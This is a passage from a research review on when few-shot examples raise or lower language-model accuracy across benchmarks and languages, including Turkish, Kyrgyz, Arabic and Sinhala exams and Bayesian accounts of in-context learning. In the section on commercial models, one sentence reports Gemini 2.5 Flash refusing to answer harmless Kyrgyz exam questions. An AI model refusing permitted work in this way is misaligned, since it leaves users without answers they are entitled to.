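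On Turkish exams, however, many tuned models did gain. In *TurkishMMLU*, Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested twelve open models on 900 high-school questions with five options each, again with probability scoring. Each letter was the correct answer to one of the five examples per subject. With these examples, Gemma 7B rose from 23.1%, close to the 20% chance level, to 43.6%. Three models labelled as instruction-tuned, Llama-3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B, gained between 7.4 and 9.4 points. Llama-3 70B, also instruction-tuned, gained only 2.7 points, from 64.6% to 67.3%. Only mT0-xxl lost accuracy, falling from 44.8% to 33.9%.

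Yüksel and colleagues attribute mT0's loss of accuracy to its makers' focus on zero-shot use. BLOOMZ, which lost accuracy on the Arabic test, comes from the same project, which tuned both models on many tasks at once. This suggests that the kind of tuning matters, as well as whether a model is tuned at all. The effect of demonstrations on a single model can also vary by benchmark, since Gemma 7B gained 20.5 points on the Turkish exams and lost 2.5 on the Chinese finance exams.

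The contrast between base and tuned models is largest in models that read images as well as text. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 such models on nine kinds of question with two to four options, such as counting objects or choosing the right caption. The base version of Qwen2-VL 7B scored 36.2% with no examples and 79.1% with four random ones. The 2B base version went from 18.4% to 62.2%, and the base version of xGen-MM (about 4 billion parameters) from 15.8% to 38.4%. Scores of 18.4% and 15.8% are below chance even for four options, so the program that extracted the answers must have failed on many of the zero-shot replies.

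The tuned versions started with high accuracy and changed little. Qwen2-VL 2B gained 2.8 points and xGen-MM lost 1.2. Several other tuned models lost more, including Phi-4-Multimodal (5.3 points) and the larger LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave (6.7 points).

### Recent models

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that worked examples no longer helped the stronger open models of the time on mathematics problems. The problems call for a written solution and a final number or expression instead of a multiple-choice answer, but the testing program still has to find the answer in the text. All the models were instruction-tuned, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

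On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, examples in the prompt at first seemed to help. Models were instructed to put their answer in a box, but the standard testing program took the last number in the reply, which was sometimes different. Models given examples were more likely to finish in a way the program could read. After Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above the scores with examples. They then tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, and most of the resulting scores were level with zero-shot or below it. In a further test with other numbers of examples, the few gains were around 0.2 points. Solutions written by stronger models made better examples than the traditional ones, but they rarely beat zero-shot.

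Weaker models still gained after this correction, so better formatting can't explain their gains. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B all improved with examples. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, both from 2024, didn't improve, although they are smaller than the two 7B models from 2023. Training again predicts the gain better than size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that older and weaker models lack patterns of reasoning that newer models acquire in training, and that the examples supply some of the missing steps.

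There is less evidence on multiple-choice questions for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) tests ways of prompting on medical exam questions, including prompts with five examples for each question. The examples gave mixed results across the benchmarks compared with a zero-shot prompt. Ensembling, which combines several answers to the same question, helped consistently.

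GPT-4, an earlier model without that kind of training, scored 1.1 points lower with three examples on the Chinese finance exams. Some newer models do a little better with examples. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese internet slang. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks the English expression that means the same as a Chinese one. One Chinese expression literally means that the god of matchmaking has resigned. The right answer is "money over love", but all six models in the main test chose "cupid quit".

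For the comparison, Wang and colleagues used 600 expressions and prompts in English and Chinese, with either no examples or two. They shuffled the options in five different ways and averaged the results. The scores are F1 averaged over the four letters, which here should be close to plain accuracy:

| Model and prompt language | No examples | Two examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, English | 87.6 | 89.0 | +1.4 |
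| GPT-5.5, Chinese | 88.2 | 89.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | 88.4 | 89.9 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chinese | 88.2 | 90.2 | +1.9 |

Wang and colleagues call the improvement from examples significant but report no significance test. The smallest gain is about 8 questions out of 600. By the calculation used earlier for paired scores, a net gain of 8 could be noise if 17 or more answers switched. The examples probably helped a little, since all four comparisons show a gain, but the four results are not independent because they use the same 600 expressions.

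The same examples appeared to help GPT-5.5 much more when it had to explain an expression in its own words. Human raters gave its English explanations 3.1 out of 5 without examples and 4.0 with two. A language model acting as judge scored its explanations 3.7 without examples and 3.8 with them, although the two figures cover different sets of expressions. Examples can show how long, literal and specific a free explanation should be. In the multiple-choice task, the options already make most of this clear, which may be why the gain there is small. GPT-5.5 drafted many of the reference answers, which people then checked and corrected, so its scores may be somewhat inflated with or without examples.

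### Ceiling, format or interference

Stronger models might gain less from few-shot examples because they have less room to improve, because training has already taught them the answer format, or because the examples interfere with their answers.

A model that already scores 88% can gain at most 12 points. A fairer comparison between strong and weak models therefore uses the share of errors that the examples remove:

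(*A*(*k*) − *A*(0)) / (100 − *A*(0))

Few-shot examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with English prompts, and Llama-3 8B's by 8.1 points, from 38.3%, on the Turkish exams. Each gain removed 13% of the model's errors, so the ceiling on accuracy can explain why gains in the newest models look small. It explains much less about the older models. Llama-3 70B could have gained 35 points on the Turkish exams, but the examples removed only 8% of its errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo could have gained over 50 points on M3KE and gained 0.2. The ceiling also can't explain losses. Jais-chat 30B scored 62.3% on the Arabic exams without examples and lower with them, although Koto and colleagues put the highest meaningful score there at 96%, because some of the answer keys are wrong.

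If models learn the answer format in training, base models should gain most from examples, which should close much of the gap between a base model and its tuned version. The results for image-reading models fit this well. The tuned Qwen2-VL 7B led its base version by about 40 points without examples and by about one point with four. On the Turkish exams with five examples, the base and tuned versions of Llama-3 were nearly level, at 46.2% and 46.4% for the 8B model and 66.1% and 67.3% for the 70B model. The two BELLE models in M3KE were tuned from the same model, one on ten times as many instructions as the other. The one tuned on more instructions led by 6.7 points without examples, but with five examples the two scored 29.9% and 29.8%.

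Format alone doesn't explain all the results, however. Three tuned models gained 7 to 9 points from examples on the Turkish exams, even though tuning should have taught them to answer with a letter and probability scoring doesn't need a readable reply. They may have learned the format mainly from English text, or the examples may have helped in some other way. Cheng and colleagues' older models also improved with examples after the testers had fixed how they read answers. Format also doesn't explain why examples would lower a model's accuracy, since a model that already knows the format should gain nothing from them but has no reason to do worse.

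Many of the tuned models lost accuracy, as interference predicts. In some cases the examples seem to have disrupted only the way the model answered. ChatGLM-6B fell from 23.6% to 17.1% on M3KE. Since 17.1% is well below chance, the examples probably made it name a letter less often. Yüksel and colleagues describe an extreme case in Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the prompt contained five solved questions with only letters as answers, the model wrote out solutions to all five before turning to the real question. It often ran out of space before getting there, and it scored about 25%. With examples that showed the reasoning, it scored 70%.

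Probability scoring rules out this kind of failure, so mT0, BLOOMZ and Jais-chat must have lost accuracy because the examples changed which letter they preferred. Why examples would do this is uncertain. Liu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues guess that the model already understands the question and that a prompt full of examples is unlike what it saw in training. That would fit mT0 and BLOOMZ if their tuning prompts contained no solved examples, but none of these studies tested it by tuning the same model with and without examples in its prompts.

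Dogan and colleagues also found that more examples can do more harm. They gave models examples with written-out reasoning, chosen for their similarity to the question. When the number of examples rose from four to eight, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 46.0% for the 4B version of InternVL2.5 and from 71.0% to 52.4% for a variant with extra training in reasoning. The researchers suggest that the additional examples dilute the useful part of the prompt. Most of the larger models lost only a few points.

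The strongest models Cheng and colleagues tested seem to have avoided interference by largely ignoring the examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely changed Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy, and sometimes raised it slightly. Even so, on MATH, the harder of the two problem sets, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B scored slightly below their zero-shot results with nearly every method of choosing examples.

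## Comparisons between languages

Demonstrations raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on Turkish school exams and lowered it on Chinese finance exams, but the two tests also differ in their questions, number of demonstrations and scoring, so comparing them shows little about the effect of language. "The language of the prompt" is also ambiguous, because the instructions, demonstrations, test question and option labels can each be in a different language. For example, an English instruction can come before a solved question in Spanish and a test question in Arabic, with options labeled in Latin or Arabic letters.

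*KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts entirely in English with prompts entirely in Kyrgyz, so every part of the prompt changed at once. Koto and colleagues kept their exam questions in Arabic and varied the instructions and the labels. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) varied the wording around the question and, in a separate test, the language of the demonstrations. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (Tu, Xue and Shi, 2025) varied only the demonstrations.

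### Fourteen models in English and Kyrgyz

About four million people in the Kyrgyz Republic speak Kyrgyz, a Turkic language written in Cyrillic script. Turatali and colleagues tested models on 7,977 exam questions written in Kyrgyz, covering eight school subjects and medicine. For comparison they chose the 17 MMLU subjects closest to these. They gave each model no examples or five, and a program read the replies. The accuracies, in percent:

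| Model | English, none | English, five | Change | Kyrgyz, none | Kyrgyz, five | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 38.3 | 47.7 | +9.4 | 26.0 | 26.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.0 | 61.8 | +5.8 | 27.9 | 30.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.6 | 72.7 | +1.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.9 | 77.6 | +1.7 | 32.1 | 44.5 | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.7 | 43.8 | +1.1 | 27.4 | 25.4 | −2.0 |
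| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.6 | 59.2 | +0.6 | 27.9 | 28.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.4 | 65.3 | +0.9 | 28.6 | 34.0 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.5 | 74.2 | +2.7 | 31.5 | 38.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.6 | 43.8 | −1.8 | 26.3 | 26.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2 | 58.6 | +0.4 | 27.8 | 29.4 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 65.5 | +0.5 | 31.0 | 38.1 | +7.1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | −0.5 |
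| Gemma 3 1B | 33.8 | 36.9 | +3.1 | 26.7 | 26.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5 | 56.2 | −0.3 | 30.3 | 29.5 | −0.8 |

In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model gained most in English and the largest gained most in Kyrgyz. The largest Qwen2.5 and Llama models also gained most in Kyrgyz, and in both families the gain rose with each increase in size. Gemma gained nothing in Kyrgyz at any size. Changes in Kyrgyz of less than about 1.4 points could be noise, and most of the small models' changes are below that threshold.

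The English half of the result holds only in Qwen3, where it comes from two small models that did unusually badly without examples. Qwen3 0.6B scored 4.4 points below the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B without examples and 3.9 points above it with five. Qwen3 1.7B scored 30.3% without examples on BoolQ, a set of English yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 80.3% with five. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 30.3% suggests that the model had more trouble with the form of the reply than with the questions.

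### Knowledge that the examples bring out

Few-shot examples may help a model only when its zero-shot accuracy understates its knowledge. This would explain why they help Qwen3 8B little in English, where its zero-shot accuracy may already reflect most of its knowledge, and more in Kyrgyz, where it may reflect much less. Qwen3 0.6B may have too little knowledge, or process Kyrgyz too poorly, to gain from examples.

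Accuracy with five English examples may roughly measure what a model knows, and it predicts the Kyrgyz gain from examples well. The eight of 14 models that scored below 60% in English changed by −2.0 to +1.6 points in Kyrgyz, while the six that scored above 60% gained 2.9 to 12.4. The zero-shot Kyrgyz score predicts the gain less well. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B both scored 30.3%, but one gained 8.2 points and the other lost 0.8. A model that scores near chance without examples may therefore still have knowledge that examples can bring out.

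The results for Gemma 3 4B are weaker evidence for the explanation than they appear, because examples also lowered its accuracy on tests it could otherwise do. Its accuracy on English BoolQ fell from 76.6% to 0.0% with five examples.

Comparing subjects provides a second test. With examples, Qwen3 8B gained 21.2 points in chemistry, 19.7 in geography, 18.0 in physics and 15.3 in biology, all subjects a model can learn from text in any language. It gained only 3.2 points in Kyrgyz literature, where no model gained more than 3.7. The training data presumably contains little text about Kyrgyz literature, so the examples had little knowledge to bring out. Results on questions about the Kyrgyz language fit this explanation less well. Llama 3.1 8B gained 13.1 points on them, its largest gain in any subject, and even Gemma 3 270M, which is close to guessing overall, reached 41.4% with examples.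 These 360 questions may favor one answer position, in which case a model could score well by choosing that position without knowing any Kyrgyz grammar.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in older work. They trained XGLM, a family of models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, on text in 30 languages and compared it with the GPT-3 model of similar size, whose training text was 93% English. On XCOPA, a common-sense test with two options in 11 languages, four examples raised the largest XGLM from 58.6% to 62.0% and GPT-3 from 54.2% to 55.0%. Both GPT-3 scores were near the chance level of 50%. Within the XGLM family, the gain from examples on common-sense tests also grew with model size.

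### What the Kyrgyz comparison leaves open

The English and Kyrgyz tests use different questions, so a difference in gains may come from subject matter or difficulty. The test had no one-shot condition, so we can't tell how much of Qwen3 8B's 12.4-point gain came from the first example. The models also chose their answers partly at random, using a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable token), so a repeated run would give slightly different scores.

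The labels are a more serious problem. The prompts in Turatali and colleagues' appendix label the options differently with and without examples, although they write that scoring and answer extraction were the same and that differences therefore come from the models. Both prompts ask for the number of the right option, but the options are numbered 0 to 4 with examples and labeled with Cyrillic letters without them. Without examples, a model that picks the second option must turn a letter into a number and guess whether to count from zero or one. A more knowledgeable model has more right answers to lose this way, so the mismatch alone could produce a gain from examples that grows with knowledge.

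The labels are probably not the only obstacle to zero-shot accuracy. The same printed zero-shot prompt was also used for KyrgyzRC, a reading test of 400 four-option questions, where Qwen3 8B scored 71.8% without examples and 81.8% with five. Its zero-shot margin above the 25% chance level was therefore 82% of its five-shot margin. On the exam questions, which have two to five options, that share was at most about half, assuming chance is between 20% and 25%. If the labels were the only obstacle, the two shares should be similar.

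The reading test has a fault of its own. With five examples, Gemma 3 4B scored 100% on the questions drawn from Wikipedia and 0% on those drawn from literature, news and mathematics. It probably gave the same answer every time, and that answer was right for every Wikipedia question and wrong for all the others. Almost all the models improved on the Wikipedia questions when they had examples, including some that got worse on everything else. Part of the gain in reading may therefore come from models choosing one option more often.

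Turatali and colleagues report their largest gains on a Kyrgyz translation of BoolQ, where the same kind of shift seems to explain most of the rise in the weaker models. Seven of the 14 models scored between 37.9% and 38.6% without examples, and five of those seven scored between 60.1% and 62.8% with them. The scores in the two ranges add up to about 100%, as they would if a model always gave the less common answer without examples and always gave the more common one with them, on a test where about 62% of the questions have the same correct answer. Qwen3 8B rose from 39.2% to 76.9%, but only the gain above 62% is clear evidence of better reading.

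The commercial models, tested on a sample of 100 exam questions per subject, scored higher even without examples. Examples raised the scores of ten of the twelve, most by less than 6 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 66.8% to 68.6% and GPT-5.1 from 59.6% to 62.6%, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 64.0% to 59.7%. The two large gains were by GPT-5 Mini (14.7 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (15.8). Gemini's zero-shot score was low partly because the model refused to answer harmless questions in Kyrgyz.

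### The language of instructions and labels

Arabic exams sometimes label the options with Arabic letters. Koto and colleagues took advantage of this to test four combinations of instruction language and label script, always with Arabic questions and no examples. They scored the open models by the probability of the labels. These are the accuracies of the stronger models:

| Model | English instructions, Latin letters | Arabic instructions, Latin letters | English instructions, Arabic letters | Arabic instructions, Arabic letters |
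|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-chat 30B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| Jais-chat 13B | 54.8 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| AceGPT-chat 13B | 52.6 | 52.1 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 47.8 | 47.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 |
| AceGPT 13B, base | 46.1 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| AceGPT-chat 7B | 45.6 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| Jais 30B, base | 44.8 | 44.2 | 43.2 | 34.4 |
| mT0-xxl 13B | 44.5 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 41.7 |

Koto and colleagues conclude that English instructions with Latin letters work best overall, and they used that combination for everything else. The table suggests the letters matter more than the instructions. With Latin letters, switching the instructions to Arabic changed no score by more than 1.3 points. With English instructions, switching to Arabic letters lowered the score of BLOOMZ by 9.0 points and that of the base version of AceGPT 13B by 6.9. The two changes can compound. For the base version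 of Jais 30B, either change alone lowered the score by less than 2 points, but both together lowered it by 10.4. AceGPT-chat 7B was the exception and did best with everything in Arabic.

The points lost when the labels changed reflect a failure of symbol binding, not missing knowledge of subjects such as history or biology. A demonstration that shows which labels to use might recover some of those points. Koto and colleagues ran their few-shot tests only with English instructions and Latin letters, the combination with the fewest lost points to recover. In those tests, base models gained accuracy and tuned models lost it.

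Lin and colleagues did vary the wording and the number of examples together, in 2021, on a natural language inference test in 15 languages. Their prompts had no separate instruction. The English wording put "right?" and then Yes, No or Also between the two sentences, and the model's answer was whichever word made the whole text most probable. Random guessing scores about 33%. They compared this English wording with human and machine translations of it, always keeping the sentences in the language under test. Each cell gives XGLM 7.5B's accuracy with 0, 4 and 32 examples:

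| Wording | Average of 15 languages | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.2 / 47.1 / 46.3 | 38.2 / 45.1 / 46.4 | 45.0 / 48.0 / 50.4 |
| Human translation | 44.7 / 44.7 / 46.2 | 50.0 / 49.9 / 51.7 | 34.1 / 39.8 / 43.1 |
| Machine translation | 41.1 / 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 45.8 / 47.0 | 34.6 / 39.8 / 40.7 |

On average, the English wording scored highest at every number of examples, though its lead over the human translation had nearly disappeared at 32. Individual languages showed larger effects, in opposite directions. In Spanish, 32 examples raised accuracy by 8.2 points with the English wording and by 1.7 with the human translation, which had started 11.8 points higher. In Chinese, the gain was larger with the human translation, which had started near chance. In both languages, the examples helped more with the wording that had started lower.

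Demonstrations did not always make up for poor prompt wording. With human-translated prompts, 32 examples raised accuracy only from 34.9% to 38.0% in Thai and from 33.7% to 34.6% in Urdu. Switching to the English wording, with no examples, raised it to 46.1% in Thai and 42.7% in Urdu.

Examples in some languages also take up more room, because a model's vocabulary usually splits words of less common languages into more tokens. XGLM's input was limited to 2,048 tokens. On a story-completion test, all 32 English examples fitted, but on average only 18.8 Burmese ones did. Lin and colleagues dropped the examples that did not fit, so a Burmese prompt labelled "32-shot" could contain far fewer than 32 examples.

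### The language of the demonstrations

Testers who lack solved examples in a language such as Thai can easily substitute English ones. Lin and colleagues tried this on the same inference test. Compared with translated prompts and no examples, English examples combined with English wording raised XGLM's accuracy by 7.9 points on Thai and 7.4 on Urdu, but lowered it by 5.0 on Turkish and 4.6 on Bulgarian. The gains for Thai and Urdu probably didn't come from the examples, since the English wording alone produced larger gains on the development questions. Lin and colleagues found that examples from another language generally stopped helping once the prompt used English wording.

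Tu and colleagues ran a more controlled version with newer models. Every prompt contained six examples and English instructions. For a given test question, they chose the same six problems each time and changed only the language of the examples: English, one other widely used language, a random mix of widely used languages, or the language of the question. They used school math problems, XCOPA, and a word-sense test that asks whether a word means the same in two sentences. The table gives the average accuracy on less widely used languages, such as Bengali, Swahili and Estonian:

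| Model | Test | English examples | Mixed languages | Language of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | math | 57.1 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | word sense | 44.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XCOPA | 55.9 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | math | 43.7 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | word sense | 48.5 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | XCOPA | 62.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | math | 44.2 | 51.0 | 54.9 |
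| GPT-3.5 Turbo | word sense | 53.7 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | XCOPA | 63.4 | 62.7 | 67.2 |

Examples in the language of the question did best in every row. Across eight models and three tests, they beat mixed-language examples in 22 of 24 comparisons, and mixed-language examples beat English ones in 18. Among single languages, Chinese examples did best and often matched the mix. The main results include no zero-shot condition, so they don't show whether any kind of example improves accuracy over having none.

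On the word-sense test, some scores with English examples are too low for a difference in understanding to explain the gap between English and mixed-language examples. The test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With English examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.7% on the Persian questions, and Qwen2 7B scored 28.2% on the Bulgarian ones. With mixed-language examples, they scored 58.0% and 53.6%. The English examples seem to have made it unclear how to answer, perhaps even in which language. If so, much of the improvement on this test is format gain.

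A further experiment supports that reading. Tu and colleagues kept the examples in English but put an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before each one. When those sentences were in several languages instead of English, accuracy often rose, and they take this as evidence that exposure to other languages helps in itself. On XCOPA, however, the rise is concentrated in the models that were doing worst:

| Model | Unrelated English sentences | Unrelated sentences in several languages | Change |
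|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 23.2 | 33.6 | +10.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4 | 61.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 64.7 | +9.3 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 62.3 | 62.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.2 | 65.1 | +0.9 |

XCOPA questions also have two options, so chance accuracy is 50%, and the first two models started below that. A Japanese Wikipedia sentence might make a model more likely to answer questions that aren't in English, which would help most where models were failing to give usable answers. It can't teach a model the answer to an XCOPA question, such as why a man's toilet filled with water.

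Format can't account for all of the gain. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8.9 points on the math problems when the examples changed from English to a mix of languages, even though the answers are numbers, which look much the same in every language. The language of the question can also remain an obstacle, whatever language the examples are in. When Tu and colleagues translated the XCOPA questions into English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7%, compared with 71.6% when it was given examples in the original language. On the math problems, it scored 60.0% with translation and 68.5% with examples in the original language.

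### Sinhala, Maltese, Latvian and Giriama

In Sinhala, the language of most Sri Lankans, examples did almost nothing. Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues (2025), in *SinhalaMMLU*, collected 7,044 questions from Sri Lankan school exams, with Sinhala instructions and mostly four or five options. They scored open models by probability, with no examples and with three:

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Change |
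|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat | 41.2 | 41.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 35.1 | 35.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | 36.5 | 37.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | 29.2 | 29.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 26.4 | 25.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 22.4 | 22.9 | +0.5 |

Llama's results fit the explanation from the Kyrgyz test. The base model did no better than guessing, which would score about 23%. Several smaller models scored almost identically, at about 22.1%, as a model would if it chose the same option every time. Examples cannot bring out an ability to answer Sinhala questions in models that can hardly read the language.

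Qwen2.5 72B's result in Sinhala is harder to explain. Three examples added almost nothing to its score, although it scored well above chance and the 3B and 7B models of the same series gained 5.4 and 7.0 points in Kyrgyz. The reason may be that the Sinhala test used probability scoring and its prompts had no mismatch between letters and numbers. But several tuned models gained from examples on the Turkish exams, which were also scored by probability, so scoring can't be the only difference. The gap between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 72B stayed at 6 points with the examples.

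Of these language studies, only the Maltese one compared zero examples with exactly one across many models. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 open models on 11 Maltese tasks. Adding one example improved the average result on every task that requires writing text, such as translation and summarization. On classification tasks, instruction-tuned models improved clearly at judging sentiment and on one topic-sorting test, but average scores fell slightly on sorting Bible verses, news articles and EU laws by topic. The benchmark's one multiple-choice reading test, Belebele, had no one-shot run because it has no spare questions to use as examples.

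The averages also leave out mT0 and BLOOMZ because examples lowered their scores, as they did on other exams. Leaving them out makes a first example look more helpful than it was across all 55 models. It also removes one of the strongest models from the comparison, since the largest mT0 was second-best overall without examples.

Micallef and Borg also translated the instructions into Maltese, which generally made results worse. Classification results fell more with one example than with none. Even models trained on Maltese instruction data did worse, perhaps because the instructions in that data were in English and only the examples were in Maltese. This agrees with the Arabic and XGLM results, in which English wording was usually the safer choice.

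Unlike the Kyrgyz test, *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same questions in English, Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya. Native speakers translated 500 randomly chosen MMLU questions into Giriama and corrected a machine translation into Latvian. Without examples, OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama. Differences in difficulty between exams can't explain the 22-point gap between English and Giriama, though translation may explain a little of it. For example, one question asks what kind of ocean Columbus sailed in a nursery rhyme, and the answer, "blue", is easy only for someone who knows the English rhyme.

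This study's zero-shot and five-shot scores can't be compared directly because they cover different questions. The zero-shot runs used all 500 questions, but the five-shot runs included only subjects with at least six questions. The study also tested chain of thought, which can change accuracy by itself. The difference between a zero-shot and a few-shot score measures the effect of the examples only if both runs used the same questions and either both or neither used chain of thought.

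## Theory, and experiments that alter the examples

A solved question in the prompt can raise a model's score on questions about other topics. One explanation is that the example shows the model which task to do. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) call this task location in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argue that GPT-3 had already learned its tasks in training, and that the examples in a prompt mainly help it find the right one.

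They tested the idea on translation from French to English, because a few sentence pairs can't teach much French. They compared the wording of the GPT-3 paper with a bare prompt that gave only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon. The scores are BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one:

| Wording | Model | No examples | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
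| GPT-3 paper | Babbage | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-3 paper | Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare | Babbage | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Bare | Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

The first example raised the score by 5 to 6 points with one wording and lowered it by 5 to 6 with the other. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuing story. They also write that the bare prompt without examples beats the GPT-3 wording with ten examples, but that holds only for Curie, the larger model. The experiment shows that better wording can replace an example, but it covers only one task and two models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

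### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. A model in training has to work out what kind of document it is reading, because the kind of document affects the next word. Biographies on Wikipedia, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind a concept. Given a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the concept continues with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over all the concepts it considers possible:

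*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | concept, prompt) × *P*(concept | prompt)

Each example changes the second factor, the weight on each concept. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly proportional to exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average logarithm of the ratio between an example's probability under the wrong concept and its probability under the right one. If *r* is negative for every wrong concept, the right one ends up with all the weight as *n* grows.

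The proof holds only if each example adds more evidence than the prompt's unnatural layout removes. In a biography, "German" rarely comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", and every such join makes the prompt less like the training text. Both the questions and the answers provide evidence, so longer examples help more.

Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial text in which hidden states follow one another with fixed probabilities. They then trained small models on such text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples did not help when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. In this setting, examples could only select a skill the models already had. In some versions of the experiment, few-shot accuracy started below zero-shot accuracy and recovered as examples were added, as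 Phi-4-mini's did in Dikaios and colleagues' test.

### A worked case

The same reasoning, applied to invented numbers, shows when the first example should matter most. Suppose a model given a zero-shot exam prompt assigns probability 0.2 to the reading "answer with a letter" and 0.8 to "answer in some other way". An example that ends in a letter has probability 0.9 under the first reading and 0.05 under the second, so it is 18 times as likely under the first.

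By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds of the first reading by 18. The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, rise to 4.5 after one example and reach 81 after two. As probabilities these are 0.20, 0.82 and 0.99. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points:

| Start | After one example | After two | After three | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | first |
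| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | first, but tiny |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.98 | second |

A model that starts at 0.95, perhaps because of a clear instruction or instruction tuning, has almost nothing to gain from examples. If it starts at 0.01, the first example isn't enough, and the second adds four times as much as the first.

The general rule is that the first step is the largest exactly when one example brings the probability to at least one half. To see why, let *L* be the factor by which each example multiplies the odds (18 here) and *q* the odds after one example. The probabilities after zero, one and two examples are then *q*/(*q* + *L*), *q*/(*q* + 1) and *qL*/(*qL* + 1). Subtracting gives the two steps:

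first step = *q*(*L* − 1) / ((1 + *q*)(*q* + *L*))

second step = *q*(*L* − 1) / ((1 + *q*)(1 + *qL*))

Only the last factor differs. The first step is at least as large as the second when *q* + *L* ≤ 1 + *qL*, which rearranges to (*q* − 1)(*L* − 1) ≥ 0. Since *L* is greater than 1, this requires *q* ≥ 1, or a probability of at least one half after the first step. The odds keep growing, so by the same comparison each step after the second is smaller than the one before it. With *L* = 18, a starting probability of 1/19, about 5%, is enough to meet this condition.

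Accuracy depends on how the model uses the probabilities of the readings to choose a reply. Suppose the model knows 60% of the answers, gives readable replies only under the letter reading, and samples its replies according to their probabilities. Its accuracy is then 12% with no examples, 49% with one and 59% with two. If it always acts on the more probable reading, accuracy rises from 0 to 60% with the first example and stays there. When the program scores the letters by probability, examples no longer raise accuracy in this way.

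### Where the evidence doesn't add up so neatly

The worked case assumes that every example is equally informative. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested that assumption by varying how often the examples in a prompt distinguished between two competing tasks. It found that evidence for the right task grew in proportion to the number of examples when some of them were informative, but stayed at zero when none were.

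Tasks also differ in how much one example reveals about them. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) searched models' processing of one-shot prompts for a word naming the task, such as "capital", and found that models recognized the task on some datasets but not others. Pairing Germany with Berlin points clearly to capitals, but the word "sentiment" did not clearly appear when the example was a film review labeled "negative".

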